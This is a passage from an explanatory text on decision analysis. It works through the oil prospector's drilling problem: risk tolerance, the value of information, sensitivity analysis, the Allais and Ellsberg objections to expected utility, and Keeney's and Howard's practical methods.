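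−R × ln(average of exp(−x/R)).

For drilling untested with R at 100, the average is 0.5 × 2.014 + 0.3 × 0.607 + 0.2 × 0.135 = 1.216. The natural logarithm of 1.216 is 0.195, so the certainty equivalent is −19.5. The full results are:

| Certainty equivalent | Expected value only | R = 200 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill untested | 20 | −3.3 | −19.5 |
| Drill after no structure | −30.5 | −41.0 | −47.8 |
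| Drill after open structure | 32.9 | 8.3 | −9.7 |
| Drill after closed structure | 87.5 | 60.0 | 35.2 |
| Best plan with a free test | 32.5 | 15.9 | 7.4 |
| Best plan with a test costing 10 | 22.5 | 5.9 | −2.6 |
| Best choice | Test | Test | Walk away |

At R = 200, the prospector should still test and drill on an open or closed structure, but would no longer drill without the test. At R = 100, an open structure isn't encouraging enough to justify drilling, and drilling only on a closed structure isn't worth the cost of the test, so the best choice is to let the right lapse. Testing is the best choice for every prospector with a risk tolerance above about $136,000, including one who goes by expected value alone.

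The prospector's answers about gambles fitted a risk tolerance of about $100,000, so walking away is their best choice among these options. They could do better by bringing in a partner, an option that is easy to overlook. If two people with this risk tolerance share every cost and payoff equally, each faces amounts half as large, which has the same effect on the choice as doubling the risk tolerance. The test plan is then worth about $2,950 to each of them, half of the $5,900 it would be worth to one person with a risk tolerance of $200,000. Sharing risk in this way helps to explain why drillers form syndicates.

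A formula hides how much the answer can depend on the curve. Harvard's *Unit IV Case Study*, a class exercise adapted from Raiffa's 1968 book, uses these payoffs and probabilities but describes the prospector's attitude in words. The prospector has $100,000 and makes three statements:

- An even chance of gaining $300,000 or losing the whole $100,000 is just acceptable.
- An even chance of $300,000 or nothing is worth $100,000 for certain.
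- To avoid an even chance of losing everything, the prospector would give up $60,000.

If losing 100 has a utility of 0 and gaining 300 has a utility of 1, the first statement implies a utility of 0.5 for no change. The second then implies 0.75 for a gain of 100, and the third implies 0.25 for a loss of 60. In the exercise, students draw a curve through these five points and consider how much the answer depends on arbitrary features of the curve.

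The best choice depends entirely on the utilities assigned to amounts between the five points. Joining the points with straight lines gives the test plan an expected utility of 0.495, just below the 0.5 for walking away. A smooth curve through the same points gives slightly higher utilities of 0.135 for −80, 0.464 for −10, 0.619 for 40 and 0.887 for 190. These raise the test plan's expected utility to 0.507, making it the best choice. Nothing the prospector has said favours one curve over the other. An analyst could ask more questions, but the two options are so close that the prospector gives up very little by choosing either.

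### What information is worth

The value of information is the most a person should pay to learn something before choosing. For someone who chooses by expected value, it is the expected value of the best plan when the information is free, minus the expected value of the best plan without it.

Perfect information is the easiest case to calculate. If an infallible geologist could say what the plot contains, the prospector would drill on wet and soaking plots and leave the dry ones. Before hearing the answer, the prospector can expect 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 55. Without it, the best choice is to drill for an expected 20, so perfect information is worth 35. The same figure can be reached another way. The geologist's answer changes the decision only on a dry plot, where it saves the prospector 70, and 0.5 × 70 = 35. Drawing an event too early in a tree treats the person as already having this kind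 of knowledge. The extra 3.6 in the raincoat example was the value of perfect information about the rain.

The seismic test is worth 32.5 − 20 = 12.5. That is the most the prospector should pay for it, and at a price of 10 it leaves a gain of 2.5. Raiffa and Schlaifer called the 12.5 the expected value of sample information and the 2.5 the net gain of sampling. With software, the quickest way to find what a test is worth is to set its price to zero and solve the tree again. SAS's software manual *The DTREE Procedure* does this for a version of the oil problem with different figures. The expected value rises from $140,000 without the test to $180,100 with a free one, so the test is worth $40,100. Because it costs $60,000, the prospector should drill without it.

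The test's entire value of 12.5 comes from the cases where the crew finds no structure. The prospector then avoids drilling at an average loss of 30.5, and since this result has a probability of 0.41, the test is worth 0.41 × 30.5 = 12.5. After an open or closed structure, the prospector drills, as they would have without the test. Information that can't change the choice is worth nothing, however much it changes the probabilities. For example, suppose the chance of a dry plot is 0.25 instead of 0.5, with the chances of wet and soaking still in the ratio of 3 to 2. If the crew then finds no structure, the chance of a dry hole almost doubles, to 0.48, but drilling is still worth about 7 on average. The prospector will therefore drill whatever the crew reports, and shouldn't pay even one dollar for the test.

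Oil & Gas Journal's *The Value of Seismic Information* turns this into three conditions. The information must be relevant (it bears on the uncertain event), material (the decision depends on it) and economic (it is worth more than it costs). The test in the example just given is relevant but not material, while the SAS version is relevant and material but uneconomic.

People may have good reasons to pay more than 12.5 for the test, but those reasons involve choices that the tree leaves out. For example, the test may reassure a nervous partner or show whether the neighbouring plot is worth bidding on. If the result would affect a bid on that plot, the bid should have its own decision node, and the value of the test will rise.

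The value of perfect information gives a quick way to rule out studies. No survey of this plot can be worth more than 35 to a prospector who goes by expected value, so one priced at 40 can be rejected without further analysis. The limit changes as evidence comes in. After an open structure, perfect information would be worth 30, because there is still a 0.429 chance of losing 70. After a closed structure it would be worth 14.6. After no structure it would be worth 20.7, because the prospector would otherwise not drill and might miss oil. A second survey costing 16 could be worth considering after an open structure, but never after a closed one.

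Howard worked out the same idea in *Information Value Theory*, a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson reprint. He imagined a clairvoyant who sells answers, and compared this figure to the ideal engine of thermodynamics, which nobody can build but which shows how good a real engine could be. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. The best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. The gains from clairvoyance are:

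| What the company learns | Expected profit | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27/96 | |
| Its own cost | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | 56/96 | 29/96 |

The company should spend very little on cost accountants and a lot on finding out about its rivals. Learning both its own cost and the rival bid is worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values. If the company knows the rival bid, it can undercut it, and if it also knows its own cost, it can avoid doing so at a loss. An analyst who values each one separately may therefore reject two studies that are worth buying together.

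Caution can raise or lower the value of information. The seismic test is worth 12.5 to a prospector who goes by expected value, 15.9 to one with R at 200 and only 7.4 to one with R at 100. A moderately cautious prospector wouldn't drill without the test, so it opens up an opportunity. A very cautious one would use it to drill only on the best plots, and so gains less from it. The test is worth the most, about 18, when R is about 240, where the prospector would be equally happy to drill without it or walk away.

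### Sensitivity analysis

The recommendation to test depends on judgments that could easily be wrong. In a sensitivity analysis, the prospector changes an input, solves the tree again and looks for the point at which the best option changes. The chance of a dry hole is the obvious place to start. Call it d, and keep the chances of wet and soaking in the ratio of 3 to 2. The values of the main options are then straight lines:

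- Drill untested: 110 − 180d
- Test, then drill on open or closed structure: 83 − 121d
- Test, then drill on closed structure only: 39 − 56d
- Walk away: 0

The first two lines cross at d = 27/59, or about 0.46. The second and third cross at about 0.68, and the third reaches zero at about 0.70. Some examples follow, in which the middle column shows the best plan that includes the test:

| Chance of a dry hole | Drill untested | Test first | Best choice |
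|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 65 | 55 | Drill untested |
| 0.40 | 38 | 34.6 | Drill untested |
| 0.50 | 20 | 22.5 | Test, drill on open or closed |
| 0.60 | 2 | 10.4 | Test, drill on open or closed |
| 0.69 | −14.2 | 0.4 | Test, drill on closed only |
| 0.75 | −25 | −3 | Walk away |

The prospector should drill at once if the probability of a dry hole is below 0.46, test first if it is between 0.46 and about 0.70, and walk away if it is higher. The geologist's estimate of 0.5 is close to the lower boundary, but a mistake in that direction costs little. If the true probability is 0.40, a prospector who tests gives up only 3.4 compared with drilling at once. If it is 0.75, testing and then drilling on an open or closed structure loses 7.75 compared with walking away. Underestimating the chance of a dry hole is therefore the more expensive error, and it is the one a geologist who is too hopeful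 about a plot would make.

The test is worth most when drilling without it and walking away are equally good, at a dry-hole chance of 0.61. Before subtracting its cost, its value rises from zero at a dry-hole chance of 0.29 to about 19 at 0.61, then falls back to zero at 0.875, where even a closed structure wouldn't justify drilling.

The other inputs can be treated in the same way, changing one at a time:

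| Input | Current value | Range in which testing is best |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dry hole | 0.5 | About 0.46 to 0.70 |
| Cost of drilling | 70 | About 64 to 116 |
| Amount from a soaking plot | 200 | 75 to 325 |
| Cost of the test | 10 | Up to 12.5 |

Refining the estimate for a soaking plot would waste time, since any figure between $75,000 and $325,000 leads to the same plan. A quote for drilling is worth getting, because a price only 9% lower would make it best to skip the test. McNamee and Celona recommend using sensitivity analysis this way throughout a project, starting with a simple model, finding which inputs affect the choice, and adding detail only to those. Raiffa and Schlaifer applied the value of information to the analysis itself. If one option has been worked out, a full study of a second is worth doing only if there is a good enough chance that the second will prove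 better by enough to justify the effort.

Changing one input at a time can make the recommendation look more robust than it is. Testing first remains best if only the dry-hole chance changes to 0.47, or if only the drilling cost changes to 66. If both change, drilling untested is worth 29.4 and testing first 28.5. The prospector should therefore also vary together any inputs that might be wrong in the same direction.

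A sensitivity analysis can also settle an argument. If three partners put the chance of a dry hole at 0.48, 0.55 and 0.65, they should still all vote for the test on these payoffs, and follow the same rule for drilling afterwards. Raiffa and Schlaifer noted that when a group agrees on everything except the prior probabilities, one strategy may be best, or nearly best, for all its members.

Some researchers account for the doubt by letting people state a range for each probability instead of a single number. An option then drops out only if some other option is better for every probability in the ranges. In *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011), a version of the oil problem with such ranges still has a single answer, which is to drill without testing. The procedure folds back sets of surviving strategies instead of single values, and needs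 to compare only two or three strategies at a time.

Often more than one option remains. *Decision Making with Interval Influence Diagrams* (2013) allows ranges of 0.05 on parts of the oil problem and lists the decisions that are still admissible after each test result. With the figures used here, if a geologist will say only that the chance of a dry hole is between 0.45 and 0.55, either drilling without a test or testing first could be best. Compared with drilling at once, testing loses less than $500 at one end of the range and gains about $5,500 at the other, so most prospectors would pay for the test.

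## Why choose by expected utility, and two famous objections

Folding back ranks the prospector's options by their average utility. The justification is that anyone who accepts a few simpler principles about preferences is committed to choosing by expected utility. An average is not obviously the right measure, because two gambles can have the same average and very different spreads. According to the second edition of Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), some economists before the 1940s wanted the range or variance of the results to count as well.

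### The principles

- **Ordering:** a person can compare any two options, and the comparisons never run in a circle.
- **Replacement:** swapping one part of a gamble for something equally good leaves the whole gamble as good as it was. If a wet plot and $30,000 in cash are equally good, it doesn't matter which of them the "wet" branch leads to.
- **Sure thing:** if two options have the same result under some event, that result doesn't affect the choice between them.

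Edwards and colleagues defend the principles by pointing to what happens to people who persistently break them. Suppose a prospector prefers plot A to plot B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $100 for each improvement. A trader can swap the prospector's A for C, then C for B, then B for A, leaving the prospector with the original plot and $300 less.

Breaking the replacement principle is costly in a similar way. Suppose a prospector prefers plot B to plot A, but prefers a ticket that gives A if a coin lands heads to a ticket that gives B if it lands heads. The prospector owns the B ticket and pays $100 to exchange it for the A ticket. If the coin lands heads, the prospector gets plot A and pays another $100 to exchange it for plot B. If it lands tails, the prospector has paid $100 for nothing. Either way, the prospector would have been better off keeping the B ticket.

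A sensible person would notice what the trader was doing and stop, so the argument shows that such preferences are a bad guide to action, not that anyone will lose a fortune through them. It also doesn't support the half of the ordering principle that requires a person to be able to compare any two options, because someone with no opinion about which of two plots is better can refuse to trade.

Savage compared the principles to logic, whose main use, he thought, is to help people find contradictions in what they believe.

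### From the principles to a single number

Take the prospector with a risk tolerance of $100,000, who is choosing between drilling untested and walking away. In thousands of dollars, the best consequence in the tree is 200 and the worst is −80. The argument goes as follows:

1. Write down what drilling can lead to: −70 with probability 0.5, 50 with probability 0.3 and 200 with probability 0.2.
2. Replace each amount with a chance of the best consequence (and otherwise the worst) that the prospector finds equally good. For −70 this is a 0.10 chance, and for 50 it is a 0.77 chance. The 200 is already the best.
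3. Every path now ends in either the best or the worst consequence. Add up the chances of the best: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.48.
4. Do the same for the other option. Walking away is as good as a 0.59 chance of the best.
5. Prefer the option with the higher chance.

The replacement principle justifies step 2, because each swap leaves drilling as good as before. The ordering principle connects the steps. Drilling is as good as the 0.48 chance, and walking away is as good as the 0.59 chance. The 0.59 chance is better, so the prospector should walk away.

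The 0.48 is the expected utility of drilling, since the chances in step 2 are the utilities of the three amounts. Expected utility also reflects the spread of the results, because a cautious prospector demands a high chance of the best consequence before giving up a safe middling amount, and this makes risky options score worse.

The argument needs three smaller assumptions. For each consequence, there must be some chance of the best consequence that the prospector considers exactly as good. The prospector must always prefer a higher chance of the best consequence to a lower one. And the prospector must care only about the overall chance, not how many stages it comes in, which excludes a taste for suspense.

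The steps don't require consequences to be amounts of money. In the lecture notes *Foundations and Tools for Operations Research and the Management Sciences*, Raiffa used an exercise about a Mr. Belmont, who faces two gambles over six consequences labelled only A to F. Mr. Belmont ranks the consequences and, for each of the middle four, states the chance of F that he considers equivalent. Students must say which gamble he should take and name the principles they relied on.

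These steps take the probabilities of dry, wet and soaking as given. Savage's theory derives them too, from a person's choices among bets. In his system, someone who would rather stake a prize on "dry" than on "wet" thinks "dry" more likely. This works only if the person's preference between the two bets doesn't change with the size of the prize, and if their choices follow the sure-thing principle. The two best-known objections both involve cases in which reasonable people break that principle.

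### Allais's two choices

The French economist Maurice Allais proposed two choices in the early 1950s. With the prizes people usually quote, the first choice is between:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing

The second choice is between:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing

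Many people choose A and D. In the first choice, they don't think a chance at $5 million is worth even a small risk of getting nothing. In the second, the chances of winning are almost the same, so they choose the much bigger prize.

No utilities fit this pair of answers. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $5 million a utility of 1, and $1 million a utility of *u*. Preferring A to B means that

*u* > 0.10 + 0.89*u*, so 0.11*u* > 0.10.

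Preferring D to C means that 0.10 > 0.11*u*. The two inequalities can't both be true. A person whose *u* is above 10/11, or about 0.91, should choose A and C, and a person whose *u* is below that should choose B and D. Greater caution can't explain the common answers, because it raises *u* in both choices.

Savage showed where the conflict lies by turning the gambles into a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. The prizes, in millions of dollars, are:

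| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If those tickets shouldn't affect the choice, only tickets 1 to 11 matter, where A is identical to C and B is identical to D.

Savage first chose A and D. After drawing up the table, he asked himself whether he would give up a fortune he was certain to get for a ten-in-eleven chance of a fortune five times as large. He decided that he wouldn't, and changed his second answer to C, though he still felt drawn to D. He compared his original choice of D to the mistake of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who adds a radio because $93.85 seems small next to the price. If the man already owned the car, he would never pay that much for a radio.

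We can also draw the two choices as decision trees. In the first tree:

- Tickets 12–100 (probability 0.89): $1 million
- Tickets 1–11 (probability 0.11): choose
  - Take $1 million
  - Take a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing

The second tree is the same, except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing. Folding back begins at the choice after tickets 1 to 11. That choice is identical in the two trees, so folding back must give the same answer in both. If *u* is 0.95, for example, the sure million has an expected utility of 0.95 and the gamble has 0.91. The expected utility of A is then 0.0045 higher than that of B, and C is higher than D by the same amount.

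In Allais's version the person chooses before the draw, while in the trees the person chooses after learning that the ticket is one of the first eleven. Folding back treats these as the same problem because, by the replacement principle, it replaces the decision node with its value, whatever the rest of the tree contains.

People who answer A and D can behave in two ways in the second tree. Some will plan to gamble but take the sure million when they reach the node, which makes their plan useless. Others will stick to the gamble, although they would refuse it at the same node in the first tree. For them, the value of a node depends on what other tickets would have paid, even after they know those tickets didn't come up, so they can't fold back the tree and would have to compare complete strategies.

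A defender of A and D can say that the table leaves out regret. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 will regret giving up a certain million far more than someone who ends up with nothing after choosing D. If the regret is part of the consequence, the two zeros in the table are different, and A and D no longer conflict. If *u* is 0.90, the person prefers D to C, since 0.10 is more than 0.099. To prefer A to B as well, they must count the regret as a loss of more than 0.1, which is a tenth of the distance in utility between nothing and $5 million. Someone who expected to brood on it for years might count it that heavily.

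Savage accepted that redescribing the consequences is sometimes legitimate. A pilot who risks his life on a stunt seems to break the theory, but he doesn't if he needs to convince his colleagues of his courage and the consequences are redescribed to include this. Savage also warned that some redescriptions are so strained that they make the theory true by definition. The sum above is a safeguard, because to work it out the person has to state how much the regret is worth.

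### Ellsberg's urns

In Allais's choices, everyone knows the probabilities. The economist Daniel Ellsberg questioned whether people always have probabilities for uncertain events. The best-known example in his paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) uses two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. You bet on a colour and win $100 if a ball drawn from an urn matches it.

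Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn. But they would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and the same goes for black. If these choices reflected probabilities, red and black from the unknown urn would each have a probability below 0.5. The two must add up to 1, so no probabilities fit these choices.

Another of Ellsberg's examples breaks the sure-thing principle directly. A single urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The bets pay as follows:

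| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| On black | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly prefer betting on red to betting on black in the first pair, and betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow in the second. Within each pair, yellow pays the same under either bet, so it shouldn't affect the choice. The first preference implies that black's probability is below 1/3, but the second implies that it is above 1/3.

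Ellsberg collected these answers by asking colleagues hypothetical questions, often at seminars, and didn't run a controlled experiment. In *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*, a history of the debate, Zappia (2015) reports that later experiments overwhelmingly confirmed the pattern.

The pattern is awkward for analysts because they usually get a probability by comparing a ticket on an event with a ticket on drawing a red ball from a bag of known contents. A geologist who dislikes unknown odds might find a ticket on "dry" as good as one on a bag with 40 red balls in 100, and a ticket on "not dry" as good as one on a bag with 45. An analyst who asked only about "dry" would record a probability of 0.40 for it, and one who asked only about "not dry" would record 0.55 for "dry". Asking both questions reveals the gap.

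Some apparent dislike of unknown odds is ordinary caution about other people. An owner who is eager to sell a drilling right may know something bad about the plot. A buyer who lowers the probability of oil for that reason is using evidence and breaks no principle. Ellsberg held that people still preferred the urn with known odds even when they had no such suspicion.

### Raiffa's coin and Ellsberg's answer

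Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in the same journal in 1961. Suppose you may choose which colour to bet on, and you toss a coin to decide, betting on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Whichever colour the ball turns out to be, there is an even chance that you bet on it, so you have exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The right to bet on the unknown urn must therefore be worth at least as much as the right to bet on the known one.

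Ellsberg's 1962 doctoral thesis, *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision* (2001), reports that Raiffa tried this on classes at Harvard. Students might at first offer $35 to bet on the known urn and only $5 on the unknown one. After Raiffa pointed out the coin, a majority eventually offered the same for both.

Raiffa's lecture notes also include a version with ten draws, in which the player chooses an urn and a colour each time and then puts the ball back. The unknown urn has an advantage in this version because the player can learn about it. If every mixture is equally likely at first and the first ball drawn from that urn is red, the next will be red with a probability of about 0.67, while the probability for the known urn stays at 0.5. A driller choosing between a familiar district and a new one may be in a similar position.

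Ellsberg agreed that the coin makes the bet even, but replied that it helps only people who may choose the colour. In his own questions, people chose between red from one urn and red from the other, and nobody could choose both the urn and the colour. Tossing a coin does not make the odds any clearer for someone who can bet only on red from the unknown urn. Raiffa had never tested students who could not choose the colour, and Ellsberg guessed that such students would go back to offering about $5. The prospector is in this position too, because drilling pays if there is oil, and nobody is offering a bet that pays if there is none.

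Raiffa's colleague John Pratt pointed out a problem with this answer. Suppose a coin decides which bet you are offered. If it lands heads, you may bet on red from either urn, and if it lands tails, you may bet on black from either urn. Ellsberg's typical person will pick the known urn both times, and might pay a dollar to do so. But if they must commit before the toss, choosing the known urn both times and choosing the unknown urn both times each give an even chance of winning, so there is no reason to pay. Pratt thought it unreasonable to be indifferent between two plans beforehand and then regret one of them however the coin lands.

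Ellsberg denied that he would regret it. He would value a bet on red from the unknown urn more if he knew that a coin toss had given it to him, and might equally have given him black, than if somebody had simply offered it. This is consistent, but it means that the value of a bet depends on how the person came to hold it, even when the information about the urn is the same. People who stick to A and D in Allais's second tree are in the same position, and neither they nor Ellsberg can fold back.

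### Mistakes, or a reason to change the rule?

Savage set a strict test for his own theory. Anyone who, after thorough deliberation, keeps a pair of preferences that breaks the sure-thing principle must abandon or modify the principle. He changed his own mind about Allais's choices. But Ellsberg reports that Savage still wanted to break the principle when last asked about the urns, and that Ellsberg had "been reluctant to try him again". The economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the principles, as did Schlaifer. Others broke them cheerfully. Raiffa's intuition was to break them, but he felt guilty and analysed the problem further.

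Ellsberg suggested a rule that fits the common answers. The person forms a best guess about the probabilities, and also a range of other probabilities that still seem reasonable. They value each option at

ρ × (expected utility on the best guess) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility in the range),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is their confidence in the best guess. For the urn with three colours, let $100 have a utility of 6 and let the best guess be that the colours are equally likely. The range runs from no black balls to no yellow ones. With ρ at 1/4, the values are:

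| Bet | Best guess | Lowest | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| On black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| On red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| On black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under this rule, a bet on red beats a bet on black, and a bet on black or yellow beats a bet on red or yellow, which matches the common answers. As the person learns more about the urn, ρ rises towards 1 and the rule approaches expected utility.

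Suppose the prospector in the oil problem cares only about average money. The best guess for the probability of a dry hole is 0.5, and the range is 0.4 to 0.6. With ρ at 1/2, testing first (and drilling on an open or closed structure) is worth $16,500 under the rule, and drilling untested is worth $11,000. Testing leads by more than it does on the best guess alone, which gives $22,500 and $20,000. If the range is instead 0.3 to 0.8 and ρ is 1/4, every plan that involves testing or drilling has a negative value, so the prospector turns down a plan with an expected gain of $22,500 on the best guess. Ellsberg noticed that his rule often favours carrying on as before over a new venture whose chances are unclear.

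*Decision Theory with a Human Face*, by the philosopher Bradley (2015), argues for other rules on more general grounds. Bradley regards expected utility as essentially right for people who know all their options, have thought of every relevant possibility and hold a precise opinion about each. Most people rarely meet these conditions, and he doesn't think rationality obliges them to have an opinion about everything. Someone with only a range for the probability can then either settle on a single number or use a rule that works with the range.

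Edwards and colleagues disagree. They think theories that give up the ordering or sure-thing principles, or allow non-additive probabilities, are useful for describing behaviour but can't be a foundation for decision analysis. According to Ellsberg, Raiffa thought people who break the principles may just need more practice in following them.

The prescriptive approach that David Bell, Raiffa and Amos Tversky set out in 1988 is more practical. As Edwards and colleagues describe it, the analyst keeps expected utility as the standard and designs the questions so that known biases distort the answers less. If a client chose A and D, the analyst would draw Savage's table and ask again. If the client then changes an answer, as Savage did, the first answer was a mistake. If not, the analyst can ask whether regret really matters to the client and, if so, add it to the tree.

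The common answers about the urns are harder to call mistakes. People who know the theory well stand by them after reflection, and Ellsberg's rule is an orderly alternative to expected utility. But people who use the rule may have to give up folding back, and may turn down good options because they can imagine worse odds. For a decision like the prospector's, it seems better to calculate the expected utility, show how it changes across the range of plausible probabilities, and look for a cheap way to narrow that range. It is then defensible to prefer an option that does tolerably well throughout the range, especially if its expected utility at the best-guess probability is close to the highest available.

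### Small worlds

Savage illustrated the kind of problem his theory suits with a half-made omelette. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and the cook must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten:

| | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
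| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

The table covers every option and every state the cook cares about. If the cook isn't sure that one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, the table needs more states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the effect a rotten egg would have.

Taken literally, the theory requires a person to make a single decision about how to live, covering every possible future in detail. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and pointed out that nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. People have to isolate part of the problem, which he called a small world, and treat it as if it were complete.

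Wherever a decision tree stops, its end points still contain uncertainty. In one of Savage's examples, Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his $1,000. These look like three certain outcomes, but the convertible's worth to him depends on whether he gets the holiday he hopes for, and a family illness could make him wish he had kept the money. The oil tree also leaves out uncertainty when it stops at "wet" and assigns a single amount to all the years that follow.

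Savage found that a small world can obey every one of his principles and still give the wrong probabilities. This happens when the prize in a bet is worth more in some states than in others. If P is the person's real probability for an event, the one their bets reveal is

P × (average gain in utility from the prize if the event happens) / (average gain in utility from the prize overall).

This is why the prospector who had already decided to drill made bets that implied a probability of 0.83 for "dry" instead of 0.5. A small world that contains only the bets leaves out the well, so the error can't be detected within it.

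Savage thought that being misled in this way was unlikely in practice, but admitted that he had no usable test for it and called this "ground for caution". He also could not give sharp rules for choosing a small world. He thought the choice was a matter of judgment and experience, and that people agree on it a good deal in practice. The principles therefore help the prospector only after someone has decided which options, events and later years to include in the tree.

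## Using the procedure on real problems

Savage left the choice of what to include in a decision tree to judgment and experience, and Raiffa's 1968 book gave little more guidance. In his memoir, Raiffa admits that he "completely missed the boat" with the book. He had been so taken with the mathematics that he neglected how to identify a problem, specify objectives and come up with options. A prospector could follow the book's five steps and get all the arithmetic right without asking what the firm wanted to achieve.

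### Starting from objectives

Raiffa tried to make up for this in *Smart Choices* (1999), a guide for the general public that he wrote with John Hammond and Ralph Keeney. It divides a decision into eight elements, which Keeney (2004), in *Making Better Decision Makers*, also uses. They are easy to apply to the oil problem:

| Element | For the prospector |
|---|---|
| Problem | "How should the firm invest this year?" may be a better question than "Should we drill here?" |
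| Objectives | Make money, stay in business, do little harm to the land |
| Alternatives | Drill, test first, find a partner, sell the right |
| Consequences | From a loss of $80,000 to a gain of $200,000 |
| Trade-offs | How much profit to give up for less harm to the land |
| Uncertainty | Dry, wet or soaking |
| Risk tolerance | About $100,000 |
| Linked decisions | Test now, choose about drilling when the result is in |

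The last five elements cover much the same ground as the procedure so far. The first three are the ones Raiffa had neglected.

Keeney argues that people should work out their objectives first and then look for options that would meet them. In an example from his own work, he and his colleague Tim McDaniels each needed about two more days to finish a project. One lived in Vancouver and the other in San Francisco, so they looked for dates for a two-day meeting. They found none, and two separate days proved just as hard to schedule. They then asked what the meeting was for, which led them to an option that comparing dates would never have produced. They finished the project by phone, e-mail and fax, with one six-hour meeting at the end, which Keeney thinks was probably better than the meeting they had been trying to arrange.

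People often confuse objectives with options. Some of Keeney's graduate students told him that an important objective for their winter break was to go home for Christmas. He replied that going home was an option, because they could choose whether to go. The objective is what they hoped to gain by going home, perhaps time with their families, and stating it that way may bring other options to mind.

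Keeney guesses, without survey data, that people think systematically about roughly 40 of every 1,000 decisions worth thinking about. They settle 30 of these by clarifying the problem, the objectives or the options, and only six by a quantitative decision analysis. Ideally, he thinks, people would settle 750 by clear thinking without writing a list, 200 by analysing one or two difficult points, and 50 by a complete analysis. He has also come to think that eliminating bad options may matter more than finding the best one, and rough analysis is often enough to eliminate them.

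### What people leave out

Starting from objectives works only if people can say what their objectives are. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested whether people can do this by asking MBA students to imagine they were still choosing a business school and to write down every objective that mattered to them. The students then ticked the objectives that were relevant to them on a master list of 28 and matched these against what they had written.

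The 62 students who completed the task ticked an average of 13.6 objectives, only 6.0 of which they had thought of themselves. When they ranked the objectives, 71% found that they had missed at least one of their own top five, and 10% had missed the most important one. All of them had recently made this choice in real life. Two further studies and a case at a high-tech company gave similar results. Across the three studies, people missed nearly half of their objectives. The drivers and mechanics made the same kind of mistake about events when they failed to notice missing branches in a fault tree.

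One doubt about this method is that someone who reads "availability of electives" on a list may agree that it matters, although it would never have affected their choice. The researchers partly address this doubt. When participants rated objectives five days later, they rated their own higher than one that only other people had thought of, and higher than a bogus one that nobody had. So people don't simply approve of whatever they read. It remains unclear how many of the missed objectives would have changed anyone's choice. The best evidence that a fuller list helps is a 1998 study by Nutt, cited in the same paper, which found that organisations made better decisions when they considered more criteria.

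In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) investigated why people overlook so many of their objectives. They asked students to list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them what they had missed, and asked why. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about half said they had thought too narrowly and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough. The researchers then tried several remedies on weightier decisions. The two that worked well were giving people the names of categories to fill, such as benefits during a summer job and benefits afterwards, and asking for more objectives while warning that important ones were still missing. Both produced longer lists without lowering their quality. Showing people a few sample objectives helped less.

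### Howard's cycle

Keeney's advice mostly concerns what a person does before building a model. Howard worked out how to build one in rounds, so that early mistakes come to light while they are still cheap to fix. In *The Foundations of Decision Analysis*, a 1968 paper that Howard and Matheson reprint, he divides each round into three phases:

1. **Deterministic phase.** Build a model that turns choices and outside conditions into a value, without any probabilities. Move one input at a time from a low figure to a high one, and note how far the value moves.
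2. **Probabilistic phase.** Give probabilities to the inputs that moved the value a lot. Work out the possible results of each option, and compare the options with the person's attitude to risk included.
3. **Informational phase.** Work out the value of information for each uncertain input, and compare it with the price of a real study.

The person then either acts or gathers the information, and in the second case the cycle starts again with what they have learned.

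In the first phase, the prospector would find that the value of drilling ranges from −$70,000 to $200,000, depending on what is in the ground. If drilling quotes could range from $60,000 to $80,000, that would change the value by only $20,000. The prospector therefore uses a chance node for the contents of the ground and a fixed drilling cost of $70,000.

This kind of screening can miss an input that has a small effect on the value but still changes the best option, as the drilling cost does if it falls below about 64. But if the cost turned out to be 60, a prospector who had fixed it at 70 and tested first would lose only 1.6.

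Howard estimated that the first phase takes about 60% of the effort, the second 25% and the third 15%. A run of the model might take ten times as much computing in the second phase as in the first, and ten times as much again in the third, so it is worth dropping unimportant inputs early.

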